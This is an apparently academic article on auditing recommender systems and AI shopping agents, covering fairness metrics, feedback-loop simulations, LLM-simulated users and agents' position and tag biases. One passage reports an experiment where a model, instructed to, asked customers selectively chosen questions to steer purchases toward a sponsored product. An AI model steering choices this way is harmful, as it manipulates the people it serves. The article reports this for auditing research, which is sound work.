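With these four candidates and these weights, the Gini coefficient can be no higher than 0.179, and it reaches that value only if the site puts every candidate in the same place every time. A reader who sees 0.179 will probably assume a scale from 0 to 1 and wrongly conclude that exposure is fairly equal.

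A Gini coefficient of 0, which means perfectly equal exposure, can also be impossible to reach. Suppose a site has 100 items but only ten equally visible places to fill. Ninety items must get nothing, so the Gini coefficient is 0.9 even if the site divides the places as evenly as it can. An auditor who reported 0.9 as evidence of severe unfairness would be mistaking a shortage of places for unfairness in how the site fills them.

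Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, examines this problem under the name non-realisability. In a shorter account, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, give the example of a measure that nominally runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 but can only take values from 0.3 to 0.6. A score of 0.5 looks moderate on the nominal scale but is close to the worst possible result. Their remedy is to rescale the score:

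corrected score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

With this correction, the fixed list of four candidates scores 1 instead of 0.179. The correction requires knowing the best and worst possible results, which are unknown for some measures.

Rampisela and colleagues also found that some measures fail on ordinary data because they divide by zero. Others give values close to zero however unfair the recommendations are, so almost any system appears very fair. Before relying on a measure, an auditor can test it on made-up lists, some obviously fair and others obviously unfair, and check that the two groups' scores are far apart.

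Group measures also can't replace individual measures. When the site alternates the groups, women and men get equal exposure, but B and D each get 29 percent less than A and C, despite being almost as good. Rampisela and colleagues recommend evaluating both levels. But Biega and colleagues point out that if every individual's attention is proportional to their relevance, then every group's is too.

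### From exposure to benefit

Providers want exposure for the benefits it brings, and equal exposure can bring very different benefits. Saito and Joachims give the example of a site that shows mostly men for well-paid jobs and mostly women for badly paid ones. Both groups can get the same total exposure while the women end up with lower salaries.

They also show that proportional exposure can leave someone worse off than chance. Suppose two employers each look only at the top candidate. Candidate 1 has a relevance of 0.8 for employer 1 and 0.5 for employer 2. Candidate 2 has 0.3 and 0.4. The candidates' total relevance is 1.3 and 0.7, so those are also their fair amounts of exposure. The most useful way to provide them is to show employer 1 only candidate 1, and to show employer 2 candidate 1 in 30 percent of cases and candidate 2 in 70 percent. Counting only views by employers who would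 be interested, the benefits are

candidate 1: 1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.95

candidate 2: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

If the site tossed a coin for each employer, candidate 2 would get 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35. The ranking that satisfies the proportional standard therefore harms candidate 2.

Saito and Joachims propose two conditions instead. No item should benefit less than it would under a random order, and no item should benefit more from another item's places than from its own. The ranking above fails both, since candidate 2 would get 0.42 from candidate 1's places. Showing candidate 1 to employer 1 and candidate 2 to employer 2 meets both conditions, with benefits of 0.8 and 0.4. This approach doesn't need a formula that links exposure to merit, but it still needs accurate relevance scores, and somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit.

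The value of a place also changes with time. Suppose a delivery app gives two equally good restaurants 1,000 views each, but one gets them at dinner time, when 10 percent of viewers order, and the other in mid-afternoon, when 2 percent do. Their exposure is the same, and one receives 100 orders while the other receives 20. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose measuring income instead:

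income = Σ (exposure at time t × income per unit of exposure at time t)

For a fair result, each item's total income should be proportional to its relevance. "Income" can include money, orders and other benefits.

Li, Yang and colleagues tested ranking methods on standard collections of search queries. The documents in these collections had no real income, so the researchers assigned each one a pattern of income over time modelled on the records of an unrelated advertisement or online shopping product. Their own method achieved the lowest income unfairness. They had adapted all the competing fairness methods to target income, so the experiment compares ways of equalising income and doesn't show how unequal incomes would be on a real platform that had equalised exposure.

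Income also has problems as a standard. A restaurant with terrible photographs may earn little from a thousand views, and it isn't obvious that the app should show it more often to make up for that. The case for making up the loss is much stronger if customers avoid a restaurant because of its owner's ethnicity. An auditor who finds equal exposure but unequal income knows that the gap arises after the ranking, and still has to find out why.

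### What can an outsider calculate?

These measures require relevance scores, group labels and impression logs (the platform's records of what it showed to whom). An outside auditor usually lacks all three but can still get some useful results.

Without relevance scores, the auditor can't apply the proportional standard directly. But people can grade a sample of items as suitable or unsuitable, which is enough for expected exposure. The auditor can also look for items that are equally relevant by construction, such as the same product offered by two sellers at the same price and delivery time, and repeat the search many times to see whether the sellers share the top place.

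If the items are close in quality, precise scores add little. The four candidates' relevance scores would justify putting the men first in 523 of 1,000 lists instead of 500, and an auditor would need nearly 4,000 lists to tell those two policies apart reliably. An auditor needs far fewer lists to detect a fixed order. If the site chose the leading group by coin toss, the chance that the men would come first in all of ten lists is about 1 in 1,000.

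Concentration measures don't need group labels, but an auditor who wants to compare women with men often has to guess gender from names or photographs. Wrong guesses make the groups look more alike than they are. If the auditor mislabels one person in ten in each group, the 43 percent gap in the example shrinks to 36 percent. Some groupings don't require guessing because they are visible on the page, such as new and established sellers, or the platform's own products and everyone else's.

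The missing logs are harder to replace. Fake accounts and volunteers can record which items appear and where, but not how often the public makes each search. Suppose men rank first in the results for a search that people make 800 times a day, and women rank first for one they make 200 times a day. An auditor who runs each search equally often will find equal exposure, even though women's real exposure is 28 percent lower.

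Recorded lists omit providers who never appear. If an auditor sees 50 sellers with equal exposure, the Gini coefficient is zero. But if the site has another 50 sellers that it never shows, the true figure is 0.5. The auditor therefore needs a list of every provider who could have appeared, perhaps from a business register or from browsing the site's categories.

With such a list, the auditor can also compare each group's exposure with what it would get in a random order, which *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) calls random exposure. This requires neither relevance scores nor logs. Each of the four candidates would get 0.640 in a random order, so the women's 0.465 is 27 percent lower. That gap doesn't prove unfairness, since a good ranking should differ from a random one, but it is the difference the site has to justify.

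Providers hold the best evidence about how much they benefit, because sellers and musicians can often see their own views and sales. An auditor could ask a sample of them to share those figures. The sample should include people who have left the platform, because those who lost the most exposure are the least likely to still be there.

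## Can simulation reveal effects that build up through feedback?

An auditor can measure exposure over many lists and still not know why one provider gets more of it. If the system learns from clicks, a large gap may have grown out of a few early clicks. The direct test would be to restart the platform from the beginning and see whether the same providers get the most exposure. Nobody can do this with a real platform, but an auditor can in a simulation, where a program stands in for both the users and the recommender.

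### Two equally good items

Suppose a site lists two equally good items, A and B, and always puts the one with more past clicks first. The first place draws a click from 30 percent of viewers and the second from 10 percent, whichever item is there, and nobody clicks both. The site starts with no clicks and breaks ties by coin toss. Whichever item is ahead then gets three of every four new clicks:

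0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%

An early lead therefore tends to become permanent. If one item is k clicks ahead, the chance that the other ever catches up is (0.10 / 0.30)ᵏ. That is 1 in 3 for a lead of one click, 1 in 243 for a lead of five and about 1 in 59,000 for a lead of ten. After 1,000 viewers, the leader will typically have about 300 clicks and the other item about 100. Even if B were twice as good as A, it could stay in second place, because 20 percent of viewers would click on it there, while 30 percent would click on A in first place.

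This system passes a perturbation test. If the auditor swaps the items' names but not their click histories, the item with the longer history still ranks first, so the names make no difference. Measuring exposure doesn't reveal the problem either. In the long run the leader gets 75 percent of the attention and 75 percent of the clicks, so an auditor who used clicks to measure relevance would find exposure exactly proportional to relevance.

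The auditor can detect the loop by running the site many times from the start. Item A wins about half of the runs and item B wins the rest, so quality can't decide the winner. If the site instead shows the items in random order, each gets clicks from 20 percent of viewers, and total clicks stay the same.

Providers who join late are hurt most. If most established sellers are men, and women join when their rivals already have ten clicks, a rule that ignores gender will keep nearly all the women in second place. Patro and colleagues call the established sellers' lead a first-exposed advantage and warn that continually rebalancing exposure may not overcome it.

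### Building a simulation

A real platform has far more items, and its users have different tastes, so the auditor needs a program instead of a formula. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, built an early example. Their design shows the decisions that an auditor has to make:

1. **User model.** Each of 100 simulated users has fixed tastes and can judge most of an item's value before choosing it. The user picks the item with the highest (apparent value × n^−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list. An item in second place therefore has to look about 1.74 times as good as the first to win.
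2. **Item pool.** Ten new items arrive in every round, and a user can choose each item only once.
3. **Recommender.** The researchers tested four common methods, such as recommending the most popular items. They added a random order and an "ideal" recommender that knows everyone's true tastes.
4. **Retraining schedule.** The recommender learns either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round after the first ten.
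5. **Outcome.** The program records how similar users' choices become, how much value users get and how unevenly choices are spread over items.
6. **Comparison without the loop.** The random and ideal recommenders don't learn from users' choices, and the version that trains once goes round the loop only once.

The experiment needs to compare single with repeated training because people with similar tastes would choose similar items even without the feedback loop. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a simulation tool, rebuilds the experiment and makes the same comparison to isolate the loop's effect.

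Averaging over ten simulation runs, Chaney and colleagues found that the feedback loop made users' choices more alike without giving them more value, and that further cycles strengthened the effect. The users whose choices converged most also got the least value, which suggests that the recommender steered people with unusual tastes towards items that suited others better.

The third decision is the hardest for an outside auditor, because the real recommender is secret. Suppose the site with two items divides each item's clicks by the usual click rate for its position. A's 300 clicks in first position and B's 100 in second then indicate the same quality (300 / 0.30 = 100 / 0.10), and the feedback loop disappears. An auditor who assumed the site used raw click counts would report a harm the site had already fixed.

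### The amplification paradox

Early audits found that YouTube's recommendations led to extreme videos, but real people's browsing records suggested that viewers mostly reached such videos in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to explain how both findings could be true.

The model has 600 users, whose politics range from left to right, and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step, the recommender offers a user 20 items based on what the ten most similar users have consumed.

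In the first experiment, users picked at random from the recommendations, much as a bot does. Wherever they started, they saw more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps.

In the second experiment, users were more likely to pick items they valued more. Under this assumption, centrists rarely saw or chose extreme items. Even users who started on the far right chose no more far-right content than they would have picked from the whole catalogue without the recommender. Compared with that baseline, the recommender reduced the consumption of extreme content.

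Centrists avoid extreme items in the simulation because the model assumes they get little value from them. The result for far-right users is more informative. It fits the YouTube experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the people whose histories they had copied. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that the effect depends on how niche a topic is, not on its politics, so it could equally apply to videos about Japanese carpentry.

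However, the simulated users' tastes never change, so the model can't be used to test whether recommendations gradually give people a taste for extreme content.

### Shoppers simulated by a language model

Some newer simulations use a language model instead of a formula to make users' choices. Unlike the AI-run accounts that browsed X, these simulated users get recommendations from a system that the researchers run and can retrain.

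*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones. A traditional recommender scores every item in the catalogue. A generative one represents each item as a short series of codes and produces the codes one at a time, much as a language model produces words.

The researchers started with the histories of 4,905 Amazon customers who had reviewed office products and 19,412 who had reviewed toys. A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a profile of each customer and then made choices in that role. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender showed every simulated customer five items, the customer chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender with the new choices added to its data.

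They measured the overlap between two customers' lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of five items with one in common score 1/9, or about 0.11. They also calculated the Gini coefficient of exposure across items.

| Recommender | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini coefficient, toys (first to last cycle) |
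|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing what customers see. The results for office products support this, but on toys OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four recommenders. The results also look worse for sellers, because exposure became more concentrated under every recommender. On toys, both generative systems started and finished with more concentrated exposure than either traditional one.

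The generative systems' recommendations also became concentrated in fewer broad regions of the catalogue, which can't be seen from the lists alone. The first code in a series identifies the region. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27.0 percent of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 86.6 percent in the last.

The design probably makes the loop stronger than it would be in a real shop. Simulated customers have to choose one of the five items on offer and can't search or leave, so every new training record comes from a recommendation. Yang and colleagues also ran each setting only once, although a second run can lock in a different winner, as the two-item site shows. They did not calibrate their customers against real behaviour, and they present the results as a comparison of recommenders under the same conditions, not as an estimate of how severe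 the narrowing is in practice.

### How much of the data comes from the recommender?

Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *EchoTrace*, made the recommender's share of the new data something they could vary. They took real records of film ratings, book purchases and business reviews, and divided the later part of each into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had really consumed. The researchers then built the new training data from a mixture:

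new records = α × recommended items + (1 − α) × items the person really chose

With α = 1, users accept everything the system recommends. With α = 0.5, half of the new records are real choices.

The researchers tested three recommenders that use language models in different ways. One uses the model to generate extra training data, another to write profiles of users and items, and the third, A-LLMRec, to make the recommendations. Errors appeared before the feedback loop began. The profiles gave 93 percent of film viewers the wrong occupation and described many as film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. Between 4 and 13 percent of A-LLMRec's recommendations were for items that weren't in the catalogue.

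The first two systems recommended more popular items than people actually chose, and this bias grew over the five periods. A-LLMRec showed little or no such bias at first, but its simulated users split into two increasingly separate groups. Under the same procedure, simulated users of LightGCN, a conventional recommender, separated much less or not at all.

Park and colleagues suspected that A-LLMRec was learning from its own output. For each user, they identified the past item that the model weighted most heavily. That item was an earlier recommendation for 86 to 92 percent of users with α = 1, and for 45 to 65 percent with α = 0.5. On the film data, the system's ability to find items that people really chose fell by up to 6.19 percent over the five periods with α = 1, and rose by 23.74 percent with α = 0.5.

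The drop from around 90 percent to around 55 may mostly reflect the smaller share of recommended items in users' recent histories. If the model gives the most weight to recent items whatever their source, replacing half of the recommended items with real choices would roughly halve the figure. To show that the model gives extra weight to its own recommendations, the researchers would have to compare these percentages with that share.

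Users in the α = 1 setting never reject anything, like the blind followers in the amplification paradox. Park and colleagues call this setting a stress test, not a realistic deployment. The contrast between the two settings is more useful to an auditor, because it suggests asking a platform what fraction of its training data comes from searches, subscriptions and other choices that the recommender didn't prompt.

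### Do simulated users behave like people?

Users simulated by language models can seem plausible yet behave differently from real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on 165 tasks in which a user works with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback. The tasks did not involve recommenders, but a simulated shopper who is too easily pleased would cause similar problems.

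*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more specific fault in two simulators designed for recommenders, Agent4Rec and SimUSER. Both describe each user's tastes and, separately, how active the user is, which should affect only how long the user browses. The researchers changed the activity trait from low to high, kept the tastes and recommendations the same, and recorded how satisfied the simulated users said they were. The table shows Agent4Rec's average scores on film recommendations.

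| | Half of the films suit the user | One film in ten suits the user |
|---|---|---|
| Low activity | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| High activity | 7.44 | 6.51 |

Raising the activity level increased the score by more than three points, while making the recommendations much worse lowered it by less than one. A very active user with bad recommendations appeared twice as satisfied as an inactive user with good ones. The active users accepted films that didn't match their tastes so that they could keep browsing as instructed.

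Real people show the opposite tendency. More active users gave lower ratings on average in the film data (a correlation of −0.366) and, much more weakly, in the CD data (−0.069).

This fault could easily produce a false finding of discrimination. If an auditor describes simulated men as more active than simulated women, perhaps to match the platform's records, the site will seem to serve men better even when both groups get equally good recommendations.

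Kim and colleagues propose a correction for excess browsing and inflated scores. They use each person's history to calculate how well a typical page matches that person's favourite categories, then tell the simulated user whether each new page is above or below that standard. The user must leave after two poor pages in a row. The correction reduced both problems, but the researchers' own rule now partly decides when a user gives up. Some of the evidence that the corrected users are more lifelike comes from ratings by another language model, GPT-4o, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with people.

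Simulated users may also reflect stereotypes. In *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that language models respond differently depending on a user's language, education and culture, which could distort results for minority groups. An auditor might then blame the platform for a difference that came from the simulator.

Ma and colleagues recommend having a person and a simulated user do the same task from the same description, and recording each input, action and stated reason. When the two behave differently, the simulator may be at fault, but the description may also be ambiguous or the person may have played the role in an unexpected way. The researchers therefore treat a single comparison as a way to find problems, not as validation.

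### What validation would require

*Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that researchers should judge simulations of recommenders by the standards of empirical experiments. It also finds that varied methods and poor documentation have made published results hard to replicate or generalise.

A simulator should at least be able to predict behaviour that its builders held back. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ContextSim, which gives each simulated user a daily schedule, so that browsing happens at a particular time and place and for a particular reason. Simulated users looked at 20 films and had to identify those that their real counterparts had interacted with. They were right 82.4 percent of the time when the real users had interacted with half of the films. When the real users had interacted with only one film in ten, accuracy fell to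 71.2 percent, although answering "no" to every film would have scored 90 percent. An auditor should therefore compare a simulator's accuracy with that of a trivial rule on the same test.

Reproducing the result of a known experiment is harder. Bougie and colleagues had records of 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. They gave each simulated user only information from before the test, and predicted how many pages people would visit under each version. Their predictions tracked the real results more closely than those of earlier simulators. They also used their simulator, ContextSim, to choose settings for a live recommender. The average viewing ratio rose to 0.589, compared with 0.521 under the original settings and 0.535 under settings chosen with a standard accuracy measure.

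This is good evidence that simulated users can help to predict short-run engagement, although the researchers work for a company, Woven by Toyota, and the A/B test data are private. The number of pages visited is also the quantity that the activity trait inflated in Agent4Rec. The evidence is much less relevant to feedback loops, because predicting page visits correctly does little to show which restaurants will gain or lose customers over a year of retraining. To check whether a simulation can predict those changes, an auditor would need a past experiment that tracked providers' exposure through several rounds of retraining.

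The auditor also has to vary the assumptions that nobody can check. In the two-item site, suppose 22 percent of viewers click the item in first place and 18 percent click the one in second, instead of 30 and 10. The leader's share of new clicks falls from 75 to 55 percent, and an item that is five clicks behind has a 37 percent chance of catching up instead of 0.4 percent. With the original click rates, showing the items in random order to one viewer in five lowers the leader's share only to 70 percent. The auditor should therefore put most effort into using a browser experiment to measure how steeply attention falls down the list.

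Published simulations vary in how thoroughly they test whether their results depend on their assumptions. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held under other assumptions about position, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try their model with different parameters.

### The case for simple models

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues defend their model as something like an existence proof. They asked whether two apparently contradictory findings could both be true, and one reasonable model that produces both is enough to show that they could. The model's numbers don't have to match YouTube's for this argument to work.

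In the same way, simulation can show that an explanation isn't the only possible one. The two-item loop gives A 300 clicks and B 100 without A being better or anyone programming the site to favour it. A platform therefore can't cite that gap as proof that A is better, nor can a critic cite it as proof of deliberate favouritism.

A simulation doesn't show that a feedback loop caused the gap between A and B on a particular site, where A might have better photographs. But the auditor can use it to choose an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, such as asking the site to move B to first place. If the loop caused the gap, B should then draw 30 percent of viewers. If A is better, B should draw a smaller share in first place than A did.

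A simulation can also isolate the effect of a single feature. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) points out that real applications differ in too many ways at once to allow this, while a researcher can simulate two that differ only in that feature. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) says that simulation can catch many problems before a system goes live, but that good performance in a simulation doesn't justify claiming that the system will perform well in reality. A regulator should therefore investigate a bad result and be wary of a company that offers a good one as proof of safety.

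### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

Few studies of live platforms show how a recommender adapts, because researchers have to change what the system learns and then follow its users for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a 2022 experiment of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 percent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2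 percent of the second.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75 percent higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18 percent higher. Total use stayed about 1 percent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night-time use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the campaign interrupting a feedback loop. Before the campaign, the recommender showed some users little celebrity content, so it had few chances to learn that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the recommender then changed what it showed those users. In the two-item site, this would be like putting B first for a week so it could collect the clicks it had been missing.

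The mix of content in the feeds gives some support to this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about games was 3.89 percent higher than in the other group, and the share about books was 2.41 percent lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted feed doesn't control, did not change, so greater enthusiasm for the app in general is a less likely explanation.

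Other details fit the retraining explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.58 percent after the campaign, much less than the share of games did. The theory also predicts the largest changes for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The platform's ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have received different videos for that reason alone. The randomised experiment provides solid evidence of the lasting increase in use. Retraining is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not observe the algorithm's updates directly.

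Both groups shared one recommender, so symbiosis bias could also have affected the comparison. Luo and colleagues expect that the bias made the measured effects too small, though probably not by much, because only a tenth of users had the boost.

Such an experiment could be a demanding test for a simulator. Given only records from before April 29, the simulator would have to predict that asking people to go to bed would increase their night-time use, and that this effect would shrink from about 14 percent to 3.6 percent over eight weeks. The platform would have to run the test itself or share its records, because outsiders don't have the users' histories.

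## How can AI agents that choose for many people be audited?

A search engine or feed ranks options and leaves the choice to a person, but an AI agent can also make the choice. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, compares products, fills a cart and makes routine purchases, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026). Other agents book restaurants or select posts for somebody's feed.

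An agent that buys for many people divides a market between sellers, so an auditor has to look at the sellers' shares over many purchases. Suppose two companies sell equally good staplers at the same price, and a million people need one. If people choose for themselves, each company might sell about half a million. If everyone uses the same agent and it always picks company A's stapler, every customer gets a good stapler and company B sells none. An auditor who checked any single purchase would find nothing wrong.

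Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to over 700 million weekly users. Affonso argues that a bias in a shared model is easier to exploit than a similar bias in people, because a sales trick that works on the model affects everyone who relies on it, rather than only the shoppers who would have fallen for it themselves.

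### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online shop that displays eight products of one kind, such as fitness watches or toilet paper, in two rows of four. An AI agent receives a picture of the page and has to buy a good product for a customer with no particular requirements. The main experiments, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

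The researchers first shuffled the products in each category 1,000 times, changing nothing else, and counted what each agent bought. The agents often bought mainly one or a few products and never bought some of the others, and different agents favoured different products.

To find out what drove the choices, the researchers then made 500 versions of the page for each category. Each version listed the products in a new random order, with prices, ratings and review counts varied around their real values. They also placed three tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own recommendation) and a warning that only a few items remained.

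They analysed the purchases with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical tool for studying choices from a list. It gives each product a score:

score = position + tags + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(reviews) + general appeal

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and general appeal covers whatever stays the same about the product, such as its brand. The model calculates each product's chance of purchase by dividing its e^score by the total of e^score for all eight products, the same formula that Zhan and colleagues used for competing videos. Fitting the model means finding the values of b₁, b₂ and the rest that make the observed purchases most likely.

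Adding x to a product's score multiplies its odds of purchase by e^x. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10 percent chance of purchase has odds of 1 to 9. With the tag, the odds become 2.9 to 9, which is a 24 percent chance.

The conditional logit model also assumes that if A sells twice as often as B on one page, it will do so whichever six other products are shown. This is doubtful when two products are nearly identical and mostly take sales from each other. An auditor can test the assumption by removing products at random and checking whether the ratios stay the same.

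If position didn't matter, eight identical products would each have a 12.5 percent chance of being chosen. The fitted values imply very different percentages, shown here.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first | 11 | 37 | 13 |
| Top row, second | 27 | 12 | 8 |
| Top row, third | 23 | 12 | 20 |
| Top row, fourth | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Bottom row, fourth | 5 | 4 | 12 |

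No single position on the page is best for selling to all AI agents. The top left corner is worth three times as much with GPT-4.1 as with the other two models.

The researchers also converted these effects into money. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to the score, and the price coefficient is −1.623. A seller who moved up could therefore raise the price by about 113 percent without losing sales, since e^(1.224/1.623) is about 2.13. The equivalent increase is 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) applies the same idea to sellers' marketing cues and calls it price-equivalent auditing. The conversion lets an auditor compare the effects of badges, positions and wording on one scale.

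The Overall Pick tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Sponsored tag lowered the same 10 percent chance to between 8 and 9 percent. A shop could therefore redirect many purchases by giving its own brand the Overall Pick tag, without moving anything on the page, and an audit of the ranking alone would miss this.

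Telling Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to ignore a product's position made little difference, and position still mattered when the agents received a text list instead of a picture. Adding that the customer was price-sensitive had a larger effect, almost eliminating the advantage of the Overall Pick tag with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The tag therefore seems to influence agents partly because customers say too little about what they want.

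### Model updates and rewritten listings

During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers repeated some of the tests. With the older version, a product's odds of being bought were only 7 percent lower in the top row than in the bottom row, but with the newer version they were 80 percent higher.

The update also changed which products sold, even though the products and their prices stayed the same. The most-bought office lamp and toilet paper each lost first place to another brand, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share. A seller would have seen orders fall suddenly and had no way to find the cause.

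A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. When the researchers repeated the main experiment in late September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same results as in August. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, placement in the top row now raised the odds of being chosen by 93 percent, up from 41 percent. An auditor should therefore record the date of each test as well as the model version.

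Sellers can respond to agents by rewriting their listings. The researchers chose one product in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title, using the product's real features and its rivals' sales figures. They then compared results from 200 shuffled pages that showed the old title with results from the same 200 pages showing the new one. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

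The new title made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and buyer behind these averages, but a few gains were large. A mouse pad's new title gained 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer, 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and no significant amount with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Only one seller rewrote a title in each test. If all eight did, their average gain would be zero, and they would have to keep rewriting titles to hold their positions and start again after each model update.

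### Do newer agents choose better?

Newer agents make fewer obvious mistakes. When eight products were identical except that one cost 1 percent less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to buy the cheaper one in 64 percent of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 0.5 percent. GPT-4o failed in 26 percent and GPT-4.1 in 9 percent. Some agents dismissed the lower price as a display error.

Position bias has been more persistent. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It describes the same patterns as the original experiments, including position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large advantage for products the platform promotes. *A Cue's Hidden Price* also reports a strong bias towards the first option.

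*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five language models, over 7,000 shopping sessions, with records of human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection less than it did with people. Unlike people, though, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. A switch to agents might therefore hurt sellers in the middle and help those at the bottom.

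An agent can also steer a purchase through the questions it asks before comparing products. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with GPT-6 Sol. In one example, headphones A and B have equal battery life, but B is more comfortable and A is better in another respect. If the agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, a customer who cares most about A's strength may answer "comfort", and the agent will recommend B.

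In 40 cases, Li had the model ask a simulated customer one question. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the sponsored product's share of purchases rose from 40 to 70 percent. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from a sale, but asking it to stay helpful, changed no purchases. The experiment shows that such steering is possible, but not that shopping agents do it. An auditor should still record the questions, because a recommendation can fit the customer's answers perfectly even when the questions were chosen to favor one product.

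### Agents on both sides of the market

Businesses can use agents too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or a building contractor, asks about prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one of them. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The researchers measured each customer's benefit as

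benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise.

The order of the search results had little effect on the strongest models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. The order in which proposals arrived mattered much more. Across the models, the first proposal won 60 to 100 percent of the time, and the third almost never won. Even in the most balanced case, when GPT-4.1 hired a contractor, the first proposal won 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

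Suppose one restaurant replies in one second and charges $14, and another replies in three seconds and charges $11 for the same meal. If the agent pays as soon as it has an acceptable offer, the second restaurant can win the order only by replying faster, not by cutting its price or cooking better food. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a market would reward speed over quality.

The size of this harm is less certain than the bias itself. If the competing proposals in the test were equally good, taking the first one did the customer no harm. An auditor could measure the harm by randomising the order of arrival and making later proposals cheaper by varying amounts. The bias is mild if the second proposal wins half the time once it is 5 percent cheaper, but if no discount is enough, the agent isn't comparing offers.

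There is some indirect evidence of harm. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses brings in more poor early proposals, which the agents then accept. But most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, so confusion over the longer list could be another cause.

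### Language models as curators of posts

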